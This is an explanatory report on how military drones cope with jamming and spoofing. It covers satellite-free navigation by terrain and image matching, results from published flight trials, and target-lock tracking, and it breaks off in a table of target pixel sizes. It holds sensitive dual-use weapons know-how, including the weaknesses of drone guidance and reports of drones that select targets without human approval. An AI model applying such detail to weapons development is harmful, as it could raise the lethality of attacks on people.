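# Machine-vision guidance in military drones as an answer to jamming, and the weaknesses it brings

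## How drones are controlled, jammed and misled

A military drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. Someone on the ground flies it by radio, a computer in the drone follows a route planned beforehand, or the two share the work. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an interview study for the Australian Army's research centre, Molloy attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine to small drones.

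Most of these drones depend on radio signals. The command link carries the operator's orders to the drone and its video back. Satellite navigation (the American GPS, the Russian GLONASS and others) tells the drone where it is. Jamming means drowning such a signal in noise so that the receiver loses it, and the Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam constantly. One response is machine-vision guidance, in which an onboard camera and a small computer navigate or finish the attack when the signals are gone. Both countries have worked on it since at least mid-2023, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a survey by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank.

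### One attack from launch to impact

The operator of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show video from the drone's forward camera and flies it into the target, where its explosive charge goes off. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, flew with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) writes that his drones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, all left out to save money. The operator relied on knowledge of the terrain and directions from a navigator, who watched the same video along with pictures from reconnaissance drones. Such a drone needs one radio signal to carry the operator's commands and another to send back video, and the operator cannot guide it if either is lost.

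Newer drones carry an extra module that takes over part of the job of controlling them. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes step by step the flight of a drone with one such module, the VGI-9. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Manufacturers described the VGI-9 as one of the most widely used modules.

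Before launch the crew enters a PIN code, so that a captured drone can't be used as a guided weapon. The operator then flies towards the front by video, and at this stage the drone needs a working link for both orders and video. A display shows the strength of the received signal relative to the noise in decibels, where zero means the two are equally strong. As the reading falls towards zero, the operator switches on a cruise mode, in which the drone holds its height, speed and direction. It then crosses the jammed stretch without orders, and the operator hopes the link will work again on the other side. To hold its course, the drone relies on onboard sensors. Even the simplest drones generally have gyroscopes and accelerometers to keep them level, but a drone like Jajcay's doesn't use their readings to calculate its position.

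Near the target, the operator searches the video again, identifies something to hit and activates the target lock, software that follows the chosen object and steers the drone to it. From then on, the drone needs its camera, computer and motion sensors. If the link survives, the operator can still slightly adjust the point of impact. If the link fails before the lock, the module is of little help because, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, a drone of this type still needs a human pilot to bring it to the point where the automatic attack can begin.

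Satellite navigation plays no part in that flight, but it matters far more to the long-range drones that Ukraine sends against refineries and ports, up to 1,000 kilometres or more from its own territory. These drones follow a stored route and must track their position all the way. When the satellite signal drops out, inertial navigation can bridge the gap by adding up measured accelerations and rotations, but small measurement errors accumulate. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after time *t*. If *b* is one hundredth of a metre per second squared, the position error is 18 metres after one minute and roughly 1.8 kilometres after ten. CSIS describes a belt of Russian jamming and related equipment some 60 kilometres deep along the border, and a drone crossing it on inertial navigation alone could drift well off its route.

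### Why the link fails in the last seconds

The command link tends to fail at the worst moment, just before impact, and it would often do so even with no enemy jammer nearby. Drone radio signals travel more or less in straight lines. Over smooth ground, the earth's curvature cuts off two antennas at heights of *h*₁ and *h*₂ metres from each other at a distance of about 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres. An operator with a five-metre mast can therefore reach a drone flying at 100 metres out to some 50 kilometres, but a drone one metre above the ground only to about 13. Jajcay's team often worked from up to 10 kilometres away, so the earth's curvature was seldom what cut off its signal.

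Hills, buildings and trees can also block a drone's radio link. If a row of trees 20 metres high stands a little in front of the target, the line of sight over the treetops from ten kilometres away is almost level, so the radio shadow behind them is nearly 20 metres high. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour spends about two seconds in that shadow if it dives steeply and about seven if it approaches on a shallow slope. Jajcay describes a workaround in which the operator makes the drone climb, points it at the target and lets momentum carry it the rest of the way. This is much less accurate against something as small as a doorway. Links are lost this way in peacetime too. A report to CHIRP, a British confidential reporting scheme for aviation safety, describes a film crew's drone that lost its command link the moment it descended behind a section of cliff.

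A second drone higher up can relay the radio signal over an obstacle, and Molloy's interviewees describe teams organised around such relays. Other drones replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, which jammers cannot block.

CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. Such a small device can overpower the operator's much more carefully aimed signal because it is closer to the drone. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so if the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 250 metres away, the jammer's signal arrives 1,600 times as strong. The operator's video receiver is far from the jammer, so the operator may well still see the drone's video after losing control of it. At 60 kilometres an hour, a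 drone takes 12 to 18 seconds to fly 200 to 300 metres.

Target lock works well against a jamming bubble of that size, because the operator can choose the target from outside the bubble and the software can guide the drone the rest of the way. But this depends largely on where the jammers are. In 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company, cited by ISW, complained that the Russians were placing jammers along the front line rather than near the target, so drones lost contact soon after launch. Target lock doesn't help in that case if the operator needs a live picture to choose the target.

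It is hard to say how many sorties fail for these reasons. By Jajcay's own count, 43 per cent of sorties hit the intended target, enemy electronic warfare brought down 31 per cent, and another six per cent or so failed because of jamming by his own side or interference from other drones. His count covers one team in one sector and does not separate drones that fell on the way from those that fell in the final approach. A target lock would have saved only some of the latter. The radios have also changed since. Molloy reports a shift from analogue video, which anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch, to digital links that hop between frequencies. He also reports that the radios now use so many bands that jammers along the front no longer cover them all.

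### Lost, misplaced or steered

Jamming disrupts a drone but does not give the attacker control of it. A drone that loses its command link may carry on, circle, return, land or destroy itself, depending on how its makers or crew set it up. A drone that loses satellite navigation keeps flying but can no longer determine its position. DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight*, a guide for civilian pilots, describes a mild form of this, in which a consumer drone that has lost both GPS and its vision sensors can no longer hover or brake by itself and drifts with the wind until the pilot lands it.

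Spoofing sends a drone's satellite receiver a false signal that it accepts as genuine, so that it computes the wrong position and the drone can go off course. Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and the receiver works out where it is from how long the signals from four or more satellites took to arrive. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny changes in timing produce large changes in position. The real signals come from some 20,000 kilometres up and are very faint by the time they arrive, and the open civilian GPS signal has no built-in proof of origin. A good false signal looks like normal service, so the drone's computer may not switch to another way of navigating, as it can when it detects that jamming has blocked the signal.

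Hijacking a drone means making it go where the attacker chooses, either by sending forged orders over the command link or by careful spoofing. Any successful spoofing moves the drone, because the autopilot tries to correct an error that does not exist. If false signals place the drone five kilometres east of its route, for example, it will turn west. But to bring it down on a chosen spot, the attacker must know the drone's true position and the route it is trying to hold, and must keep the deception consistent while it turns. Molloy also applies the term, more loosely, to breaking into a drone's software to read its data feed, which may reveal where the crew is sitting but does not give the attacker control of the flight.

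Events around the Baltic in 2026 show how hard it is to tell the three apart. In late March, during Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil ports, one Ukrainian drone hit the chimney of an Estonian power station, another exploded in Latvia and a third came down in Lithuania. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reported that officials and analysts suspected Russian jamming and spoofing, that nobody could tell whether Russia was redirecting the drones on purpose, and that flights of up to 1,000 kilometres magnify small navigation errors anyway. In May a Romanian fighter shot down another drone over Estonia. A spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Russia "continues to redirect" Ukrainian drones (Global News, *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace*, 2026). Estonia's defence minister said only that a drone, most likely Ukrainian, had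 gone astray after jamming (WTOP News, *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone*, 2026). Moscow accuses Kyiv of using NATO airspace as cover (Hindustan Times, *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*).

By early December Estonia had counted 39 drone entries into its airspace on 12 days, and six drones had fallen on its territory. Its new defence minister still listed route-setting mistakes among the possible causes, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). These incidents are not evidence of hijacking, because jamming, spoofing meant only to protect a port, or a planner's error could also bring a drone down in an Estonian field. Showing deliberate steering would require proof that someone chose the destination. Most of these drones seem more likely to have strayed.

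### Three functions that go by the name of AI

Ministers and manufacturers tend to call any drone with a computer and a camera "AI-powered". The label covers at least three functions, which differ in who decides what the drone strikes.

Navigation without satellites only determines where the drone is. Software can estimate movement from changes between successive camera images (visual odometry) or compare the camera's view with stored aerial or satellite pictures (scene matching). Trench Art (2026), a newsletter on the war, describes Ukrainian special forces using a downward camera and a stored database as a backup on their medium-range strike drones. It calls this terrain matching, though the term strictly refers to an older technique based on measured ground heights. CSIS reports that long-range drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints in a similar way. People still choose the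 target before launch, though the drone will go to the wrong place if the software errs. On the Lyutyi, the long-range drone reportedly behind most of the successful refinery strikes, the final approach was still mainly manual when CSIS wrote.

With target lock, a human also chooses the target, but later and from a video image. ISW describes software that stores an image of the target and keeps following it even when it moves. CSIS saw a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, in which the pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch. A red square closed around the truck, and the computer took over the flying. CSIS classifies this as "last-mile navigation", but the label is misleading because the software follows an object and can do so without a map position or any identification of the object. The pilot judged that this was a truck worth destroying, and after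 the lock a person can review that judgement only if the link holds.

Automatic target recognition software, in CSIS's account, first detects anything of interest in view, then classifies it as a vehicle, person or structure, and then tracks it. It relies on examples from its training. The kit from ZIR System, a Ukrainian firm, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, among others, and locks on from about a kilometre away. If the software marks candidates on a screen and the operator picks one, the human decides, although the software has already influenced what the human looks at. If the drone attacks whatever matches a category, people choose only the category and the area, and the software selects the individual target. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human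 intervention.

CSIS found that Ukrainian practice kept the decision to strike with people. In June 2025, ISW relayed reports of small groups of Russian drones that navigated by terrain, selected their own targets and needed no operator's approval to strike. They reportedly made 30 to 50 flights a day in what looked like tests. ISW reasonably hedged the claim, because an observer can examine a drone's cameras and processor far more easily than establish whether a human approved a particular attack. One module can also combine all three functions, as ZIR's does to a degree, so examining the hardware alone cannot establish who made the choice.

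Three questions about onboard vision remain. The first is whether it makes hijacking harder, since the drone can do without some of the signals an attacker would forge. The second is whether it opens the drone to perceptual deception, in which someone changes what the camera sees so that the software misses the target, mistakes it for something else or follows the wrong object. The third is whether anyone can call off the attack once the link is lost and the drone is still flying towards its target.

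## Flight trials of navigation by matching the ground

When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can navigate by its accelerometers and gyroscopes, but not for long. In the earlier example, a constant error of only 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration led to a position error of 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

A small error in the drone's estimated tilt can cause an acceleration error of that size. An accelerometer responds to gravity as well as to motion, so the computer has to subtract gravity, and it needs an accurate tilt estimate to do so. If that estimate is wrong by 0.06 of a degree, about a thousandth of gravity remains in the horizontal reading, or 0.01 metres per second squared. Gyroscope errors make the tilt estimate worse as the flight goes on. If a gyroscope is off by one degree per hour, the position error grows with the cube of the time *t*, as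 *gωt*³/6, where *g* is gravity and *ω* is the gyroscope's error in radians per second. The position error is under two metres after one minute and about 1,700 metres after ten.

Better sensors only delay the problem. Because the position error grows with the square of time, an accelerometer a hundred times as accurate allows only ten times as much flying before the error reaches a given size. The drone also can't detect the drift from its accelerometer readings, since in steady flight it measures the same accelerations wherever it is. It needs an outside reference to correct its position, and without satellites the obvious one is the ground.

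### Heights and pictures in cruise missiles

Engineers faced this problem in the 1950s with cruise missiles, which had to fly long distances with no pilot and no navigation satellites. In August 1952 the US Air Force began work on fitting its Matador missile with ATRAN, a guidance system from Goodyear Aircraft. An aircraft first flew the route and recorded the radar returns on 35-millimetre film. The missile carried a copy of the film and a similar radar, and its autopilot steered to keep the live signal aligned with the recording. ATRAN was hard to jam, but it worked only along routes for which someone had prepared radar film.

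Its successor, terrain contour matching (TERCOM), needs only a map of ground heights. A radar altimeter measures the missile's height above the ground, and the computer subtracts this from the missile's altitude to get the height of the ground. During flight, the computer builds a short profile of ground heights and slides it along the rows of the stored map. At each position, it adds up the absolute differences between the measured and stored heights in every square. The position with the smallest sum is the best fit.

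Suppose the missile has measured heights of 51, 61, 56 and 50 metres, and the map has three rows of seven squares. This four-height profile can be lined up with each row in four positions.

| Map row | Stored heights (metres) | Sum of differences at each placement, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 42, 44, 47, 53, 58, 55 | 45, 38, 32, 19 |
| B | 41, 45, 52, 60, 57, 49, 44 | 40, 26, 4, 26 |
| C | 38, 41, 48, 54, 52, 47, 43 | 45, 27, 17, 28 |

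The sum of 4 puts the missile in row B, with its latest reading over the sixth square. The next best placement scores 17, so the match is fairly reliable. But if the missile's own altitude is wrong and all four readings come out ten metres too high, the right placement scores 40 and the next best 44. Later systems therefore compare the change in height from one square to the next, which a constant offset doesn't affect. This doesn't help over a flat plain, where every placement gives nearly the same sum and measurement noise determines which is lowest.

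Missiles of the 1960s and 1970s could store maps of only small patches of their route. They flew between patches on inertial navigation and, at each one, matched the ground to the map to correct the error that had built up since the last. A missile that launched from the wrong place, or drifted too far before the first patch, missed the mapped ground and was lost. Every later system has a similar limit, because the drone must be inside the area that the system searches for a match.

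Early terrain matching was accurate only to within several hundred metres, which was enough for a nuclear warhead but not for a conventional one. Later versions of the American Tomahawk missile added scene matching for the last part of the flight. Computers on the ground turned satellite photographs into simulated low-level views of the route and target. The missile reduced its own camera pictures to patterns of contrast, averaged several of them and compared the result with the stored views. American forces used the system in the 1991 Gulf War. Its designers already had to allow for the seasons, because fields photographed in July can look very different in January.

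### Visual odometry and its correction from satellite images

Small drones seldom carry a radar altimeter, but they nearly always have a camera. *Evaluation of Image Matching Methods for Visual Odometry on UAVs* (2026) describes image matching as the core of most visual odometry. The software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a roof or a fork in a path, finds the same points in the next image and computes the movement that explains the shift. For a camera pointing straight down from height *h*, with a focal length of *f* pixels, a shift of *d* pixels means that the drone has moved *dh*/*f* metres. At a height of 100 metres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 50 pixels means that the drone has moved five metres. If the height estimate is five per cent too large, every computed distance is also five per cent too large, and the estimated position is 50 metres out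 after a kilometre.

Most systems combine the camera with motion sensors, which supply the scale and track movement when the image is blurred. The error then grows mainly with distance flown, and far more slowly than with inertial navigation alone. In *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025) report two forest flights by the same drone. The root-mean-square error of the odometry, a measure that gives large misses extra weight, was 8 metres over a flight of 1,371 metres and 53 metres over one of 1,256. Even an error of one per cent of the distance would put a drone about 600 metres from where it should be after crossing the 60-kilometre jamming belt that CSIS describes.

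So the drone needs an occasional fix of its absolute position, and the modern method is to match the camera's view to a stored satellite image. *NGPS* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that does this in flight. Odometry first predicts roughly where the drone is, and the software cuts that area out of the satellite image. One neural network marks distinctive points in both pictures and describes each with a list of 256 numbers. Another network pairs points with similar descriptions. Some pairs are always wrong, so the software finds the single combination of shift, rotation and scaling that fits most pairs and discards the others. Applying that combination to the camera picture lines it up with the satellite image, which gives the drone's position on the map.

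These fixes arrive once or twice a second, odometry updates 10 to 20 times a second and the motion sensors 100 to 200 times. A filter merges them in order of time and gives a fix more weight when many point pairs agree closely. A doubtful match hardly moves the estimate, and the drone coasts on odometry until a better one comes. By Sharma's figures, this weighting cut the position error by 11 per cent compared with treating all fixes alike. (How to blend such fixes with a satellite receiver that may be picking up false signals is a separate matter.)

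### From many candidates to one

A single match can look convincing but be wrong, because villages, orchards and housing blocks repeat. The usual remedy is a particle filter, which keeps many possible positions for the drone, called particles, and uses later camera views to narrow them down. When the drone moves, the software moves every particle by the same amount, plus a little random scatter to allow for odometry error. It then compares what the camera should record at each particle's position with what it does record, and gives closer matches more weight. Finally, it draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so positions that fit the view well tend to be duplicated and those that fit poorly tend to be dropped. This applies Bayes' rule by sampling, since the new probability of a position is proportional to its old probability times the probability of getting that view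 there.

For example, take 1,000 particles spread equally over four places, A to D. The camera records a crossroads, a view three times as likely at A, B or C as at D, so the next draw leaves about 300 particles at each of A, B and C and 100 at D. The drone then flies 200 metres east, and the camera records a pond. The map's only pond is 200 metres east of B, so this view is eight times as likely for particles that started at B as for the rest. After another draw, about 774 particles are ones that started at B, 97 each at A and C, and 32 at D. Another view that favours B's particles just as strongly raises their number to about 965.

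Yuan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SWA-PF*, tested such a filter on recorded flights over Hangzhou, China. Each particle has a height and a heading as well as a position. The software compares labels rather than textures. It labels each part of the camera picture as roof, road, vegetation and so on, and measures how far each label lies from the nearest patch of the same kind on the labelled satellite map. On a route flown at 200 metres, the particles gathered around one position within seven seconds, and the root-mean-square error was 6.6 metres. The best of six older matching methods run for comparison had an error of 14 metres and took more than two minutes to settle.

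If the particles still form two groups, their average lies between them, where the drone isn't. Yuan and colleagues and Werner and colleagues therefore both sort the particles into clusters before calculating a position. Having no particle left near the true position is a harder problem, because redrawing only copies existing particles. The filter can then settle on a wrong position and stay there unless the software scatters new particles.

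### How well it works in the air

The most demanding published trial was a competition held by Germany's Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, SPRIN-D, at the Erding airbase in Bavaria. Drones had to fly a nine-kilometre course through built-up areas, open fields and woodland without satellite navigation, never rising more than 25 metres above the ground. Red flags marked the waypoints. Half an hour before the start, each team received a printed map showing the waypoint positions to within about 20 metres. It then had two hours to visit as many as it could. Reconnaissance flights were forbidden.

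Of nine European teams, only three managed autonomous flights of more than 100 metres. Most struggled to get reliable odometry. Some tried satellite-image matching, but Werner and colleagues, whose team won, report that it was highly unreliable so close to the ground. Much of this unreliability is due to geometry. A camera at height *h* records the top of an object of height *k*, at a horizontal distance *x*, as if it lay on the ground *xk*/(*h* − *k*) metres further away. From 25 metres up, the top of a ten-metre house 20 metres away appears 13 metres out of place. From 1,000 metres, the shift is 20 centimetres. *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization* (2025) similarly notes that the common assumption of flat ground fails below 300 metres when the camera views the ground at an angle.

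The winning system went back to matching heights. A laser scanner measured the surroundings, and the computer built a height map of 30 to 60 metres a side around the drone. It marked where the height jumped, as at a wall or the edge of a wood, and slid this pattern of edges over a similar one made from public survey data. Like later versions of TERCOM, it compared changes in height, so it didn't need to know the drone's own altitude precisely. A particle filter combined the match scores with visual odometry and compass readings. The camera tracked movement and found the flags, but the laser scanner fixed the position.

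In six competition flights of 0.9 to 1.4 kilometres, the corrected position was off by 6 to 11 metres, compared with 8 to 53 metres for odometry alone. The correction slightly increased the error on two of the flights because odometry was already accurate. The drone carried no satellite receiver, so the team reconstructed its true path by hand from landmarks in the recordings. The team also lists the same length and duration for two different flights, possibly by mistake. An earlier test flight provides firmer evidence because the results could be checked against satellite positions. The team deliberately gave the software a starting position 32 metres from the drone's real one, and the error fell to about 4 metres once the scanner had picked up some trees.

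Spent batteries and faulty hardware ended most of the flights, and the longest covered less than a sixth of the course. The lengths and times imply speeds of 1.2 to 1.7 metres per second, about walking pace. Werner and colleagues attribute the low speed to the small size of the height map. They also found that odometry drift rose sharply when the dampers that isolate the camera and motion sensors from propeller vibration failed. The compass could be off by 30 degrees near reinforced concrete, an error that would carry a drone 500 metres sideways for every kilometre flown if left uncorrected.

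Matching against satellite images works much better from higher up. On five flight sequences at 60 to 150 metres, Sharma's system had a root-mean-square error of 2.9 metres, less than a third of the error from odometry alone, while running on a small computer that a drone can carry. The worst sequence, at 150 metres, had an error of 6 metres. These results are excellent, but the reported flight speeds are only two and four metres per second. A drone at 60 kilometres an hour would cover 8 to 17 metres between fixes.

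Longer routes show more failures. In *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested their software on 20 recorded flights in and around the Chinese cities of Qingdao and Changsha, most of them several kilometres long and some over ten. The software uses no odometry. It finds the satellite tile most like the camera picture, matches regions by what they contain and then matches individual points. It came within 25 metres of the true position 81 per cent of the time in Qingdao and 93 per cent in Changsha, but only 53 per cent on the worst route. Picking the most similar tile alone would have achieved 41 and 54 per cent in the two cities. The average errors of 18 to 19 metres exclude estimates more than 50 metres off, so they understate the overall error. Odometry can easily carry a drone past one missed fix in five if the misses are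 scattered, but if they all come over the same forest, the drone may be well off course by the far side.

All these systems start with an approximate position for the drone. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, September 2026) examines how a drone could locate itself without one. Terlizzi and Fathian flew a small consumer drone seven times over four municipalities in the Denver area, at about 100 metres and for distances of 0.4 to 3.2 kilometres. They then processed the recordings on a consumer graphics card.

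The method matches places using only the outlines of buildings. A neural network marks the buildings in each picture, and the software joins successive pictures into a small map. It links neighbouring buildings into triangles and describes each triangle, together with the three that border it, by its angles, its size and the shapes of the buildings at its corners. It then searches a public database of building outlines for similar groups, each of which counts as a vote for one spot on the map. Finally, the software tests the leading spots by pairing the buildings the drone has recorded with those on the map. If the drone has recorded *Q* buildings, the map puts *R* in view from the candidate spot, and *M* pairs are each other's nearest neighbours, the score is *M*/(*Q* + *R* − *M*). With 20 recorded, 22 expected and 16 paired, that is 16/26, or 0.62. A dense district scores badly because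 so many of its buildings are left unpaired, even though almost any pattern can be paired with buildings there.

The software found the drone on all seven flights when it searched within six kilometres of the centre (113 square kilometres), and again at nine kilometres. At twelve, with up to 277,000 buildings in the search area, it failed on two. A rival method based on the appearance of satellite tiles succeeded on five of the seven flights within one kilometre and on none at six. An answer within 100 metres counted as a success, and the final errors were between 4 and 41 metres. Seven successes out of seven are limited evidence, since a method that works only two times in three would achieve this in about one of every 17 sets of seven flights.

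With the acceleration error used above, a drone flying on inertial navigation drifts six kilometres in about 18 minutes. A method that can search that far could therefore locate a drone that had gone a quarter of an hour without a fix, which early TERCOM could not do. At the six-kilometre radius, however, the position estimate took 49 pictures on average to settle, or up to four minutes of flight.

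| Trial | Height above ground | Flights | Error | Where the software ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | below 25 m | 6 in competition, 0.9–1.4 km | 6–11 m | on the drone |
| Sharma | 60–150 m | 5 sequences | 2.9 m | on a drone-sized computer |
| Terlizzi and Fathian | 97–116 m | 7, 0.4–3.2 km | 4–41 m when successful | on a graphics card, from recordings |
| Yuan and colleagues | 200 m | 1 of 3 test routes | 6.6 m | on a desktop computer, from recordings |
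| Zhang and colleagues | various | 20, about 4–11 km | 18–19 m, leaving out misses above 50 m | on a workstation, from recordings |

A long-range drone can stay on its route and bring a refinery into its camera's view with a position error of 10 or even 40 metres. To hit a particular tank in that refinery, it needs either a more accurate fix or another form of guidance at the end of the flight.

### Snow, water, darkness and old maps

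Fresh snow causes problems for both halves of the system. It removes the points that odometry software tracks from one image to the next. *One year in a forest* (2026) compared summer and winter recordings from a ground robot in a subarctic forest and found that flat, featureless snow was the main source of drift for all three visual methods it tested. One of them drifted by more than seven per cent on winter images alone. Ploughed roads caused less trouble because their snow was less uniform. A drone sees more ground from much further away, so the figure doesn't apply to it directly, but a snow-covered field has few points to track from any height.

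Snow can also make the software detect features that aren't there. Terlizzi and Fathian made one of their seven flights several days after a snowfall. The software had already ranked the correct location first when patches of snow came into view. The network misidentified the patches as buildings, and these false buildings broke up the triangles around them. The correct location dropped down the ranking and recovered only later in the flight.

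Ordinary seasonal change most affects methods that compare appearance, and much recent work tries to avoid relying on appearance. *VISTA* (Shafferman, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reduces the scene to the positions of separate objects and compares the distances between them. On recordings from different seasons and camera angles, it recognised up to 69 per cent more places than the methods it was compared with, although it matched one drone's map to another's and not to a satellite image. *SASGeo* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) proposes matching roads, waterways, buildings and field boundaries, which stay in place from season to season. In 220 simulated trials, an overall description of these features identified the right place 59 per cent of the time, and adding their arrangement raised this to about 95 per cent. The method has not yet been tested in flight, and the paper lists ageing maps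 among the other tests still to be done.

No kind of matching works over water or uniform fields. Waves move, so points on them are useless for odometry, and a satellite image of open water contains nothing to match. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which took its test views of four cities from Google Earth, reports larger errors over rivers, in areas with little texture and where different places look alike. Yuan and colleagues had the same difficulty when buildings or vegetation filled most of the picture. At Erding, the winning drone flew largely on odometry over open ground. Planners can route a drone along roads and over towns, but that makes its path easier to predict, and it may have to approach a port over the sea.

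There is much less evidence about night and cloud. Terlizzi and Fathian flew near midday, mostly in clear conditions, and leave lighting and bad weather to future work. An ordinary camera needs light. A thermal camera works in the dark, but the software must then match a heat image of warm roofs and cool fields to a satellite photograph taken in sunlight. Cloud below the drone hides the ground completely, which stops odometry as well as matching and leaves only inertial navigation. A short gap does little harm. At 150 kilometres an hour, five kilometres of cloud take two minutes to cross, and if the drone enters with its speed correctly estimated, an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared adds 72 metres. The error keeps growing, so half an hour above solid overcast does much more harm. The drone can fly below the cloud instead, but people on the ground can then see it and shoot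 at it. The old radar altimeter worked both at night and through cloud.

The software can detect most of these failures. Over snow or water it finds few matching points, so the match scores badly and a well-designed filter gives it little weight. None of these trials tested that safeguard against deliberate deception. An opponent who altered the ground or the camera's picture would aim for a wrong match that scores well, and an average error measured over Denver or Changsha doesn't show how often that would succeed.

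War also changes the ground. Erding, Denver, Qingdao, Changsha and Hangzhou are all at peace, and their buildings still stand where the map shows them. Yuan and colleagues report that their method copes well with satellite images from different dates, but years of shelling change a town more than ordinary ageing does. Terlizzi and Fathian warn that their method becomes unreliable when enough building outlines are missing or out of place. A rough calculation suggests this could happen quickly. Each of their patterns, a triangle and its three neighbours, usually involves six buildings, and losing any one spoils it. If fighting has removed one building in ten at random, 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of the patterns survive. If it has removed three in ten, 12 per cent do. Real destruction is more concentrated than that, and a ruin may keep its outline, so some districts would remain usable while others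 would not.

Fresh satellite images would help appearance-based matching more than matching against building outlines, which someone has to redraw. A treeline near the front can disappear within weeks, so the images would have to be very recent. A long-range drone has an easier task once it is past the front, because most of the towns and roads below it are intact. Matching is hardest for drones that work over the front itself, where jamming is heaviest and the old map is least accurate.

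## How target lock completes an attack without the operator

A position fix accurate to 10 or 20 metres is too coarse to hit a truck, and the truck may have driven off since the planners chose the aim point. Target-lock software instead steers by where the target appears in the camera picture. Each picture gives a new measurement, so steering errors don't add up as they do in inertial navigation.

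### From a marked object to a steering correction

To lock onto a target, the operator places a marker on an object in the drone's video and confirms the choice. Euromaidan Press describes a lock in footage that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian FPV drone. The drone lost its signal several times as it approached. An on-screen message then showed that it was waiting for a target, and about six seconds later the word "Aim" changed to "Attacking".

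On confirmation, the software cuts the marked patch out of the picture and stores it as a template. In every later picture, or frame, it looks for the patch most like the template. The simplest way of doing this resembles terrain contour matching, with brightness in place of ground height. The software lays the template over part of the new frame, subtracts one from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker (2003), in *The Template Update Problem*, write the search as

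*p*ₙ = arg min over *p* of Σ [*I*ₙ(*W*(*x*; *p*)) − *T*(*x*)]²

Here *T*(*x*) is the brightness of the template at pixel *x*, and *I*ₙ is the *n*th frame. *W* is a rule that maps each template pixel to a place in that frame, and *p* is the set of numbers that control the rule, such as how far to shift, turn and enlarge the template. *p*ₙ is the choice of *p* that gives the smallest sum. If three neighbouring template pixels have brightnesses of 90, 40 and 200, a patch with 92, 43 and 196 gives a sum of 4 + 9 + 16 = 29. One pixel to the left, where the values are 120, 92 and 43, the sum is 28,253.

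Newer trackers use a neural network to make the comparison. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, a study of the security of drones that follow people, give the general form:

{(*cx*ⱼ, *cy*ⱼ, *w*ⱼ, *h*ⱼ, *score*ⱼ)}, *j* = 1 to *M*, = *F*(*I*_search | *I*_template)

*I*_template is the frame in which someone marked the target, *I*_search is the new frame, and *F* is the network. The vertical bar means "given", so the prediction for the new frame depends on the template. The network proposes *M* boxes, each with a centre (*cx*, *cy*), a width and height (*w*, *h*) and a confidence score. The software keeps only the box with the highest score.

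The drone then steers by the position of that box. If the camera has a 90-degree view and its picture is 640 pixels wide, a box centred 80 pixels right of the middle means the object lies 14 degrees to the right of where the camera points, because the tangent of that angle is 80/320. The drone turns right, the next frame shows a smaller offset, and the cycle repeats. Xie and colleagues describe an outer loop that processes images and plans the movement, and an inner loop that keeps the aircraft stable while carrying it out. A drone that films a cyclist also moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size, whereas an attack drone keeps closing in, so the box grows until impact.

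All this has to happen quickly on a small computer. The software must also allow for wind gusts, the drone's load and the target's speed, the developers of the VGI-9 module told the Ukrainian journalists Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko in *Robot war is delayed*. Designers therefore have to trade accuracy against computing time. *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (Borne, Notin and colleagues, 2026) compares the main families of tracker. Correlation filters, the oldest, are fast but fail easily when something covers the object or the object changes shape. Siamese networks, which run the template and the new frame through the same network and compare the results, are more accurate but slower. Transformers, which relate every part of the picture to every other part, cope best with clutter but need the most computing.

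Researchers disagree about whether a drone can run transformer-based trackers onboard. Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Banshee*, consider transformers often too demanding for onboard use, while *Dynamic Semantic-Aware Correlation Modeling for UAV Tracking* (2025) reports that newer designs are more efficient. Borne and colleagues ran one on a small onboard-type computer by letting it work at its own pace and using a simpler filter to estimate the object's position between its results. In their example, the tracker produces ten results a second and the filter thirty. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone travels 1.7 metres between tracker results.

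### How many pixels a target covers

A template has to contain enough detail to distinguish the target from its surroundings. At 500 metres, the camera in the example sees a strip 1,000 metres wide, so each of its 640 pixels covers about 1.6 metres. Seen from the side, a vehicle six metres long and 2.5 metres high is about four pixels long and less than two pixels high. Its length in pixels is 1,920 divided by the distance in metres.

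| Distance | Length of a six-metre vehicle | Time to impact at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 4 pixels | 30 seconds |
| 300 m | 6 pixels | 18 seconds |
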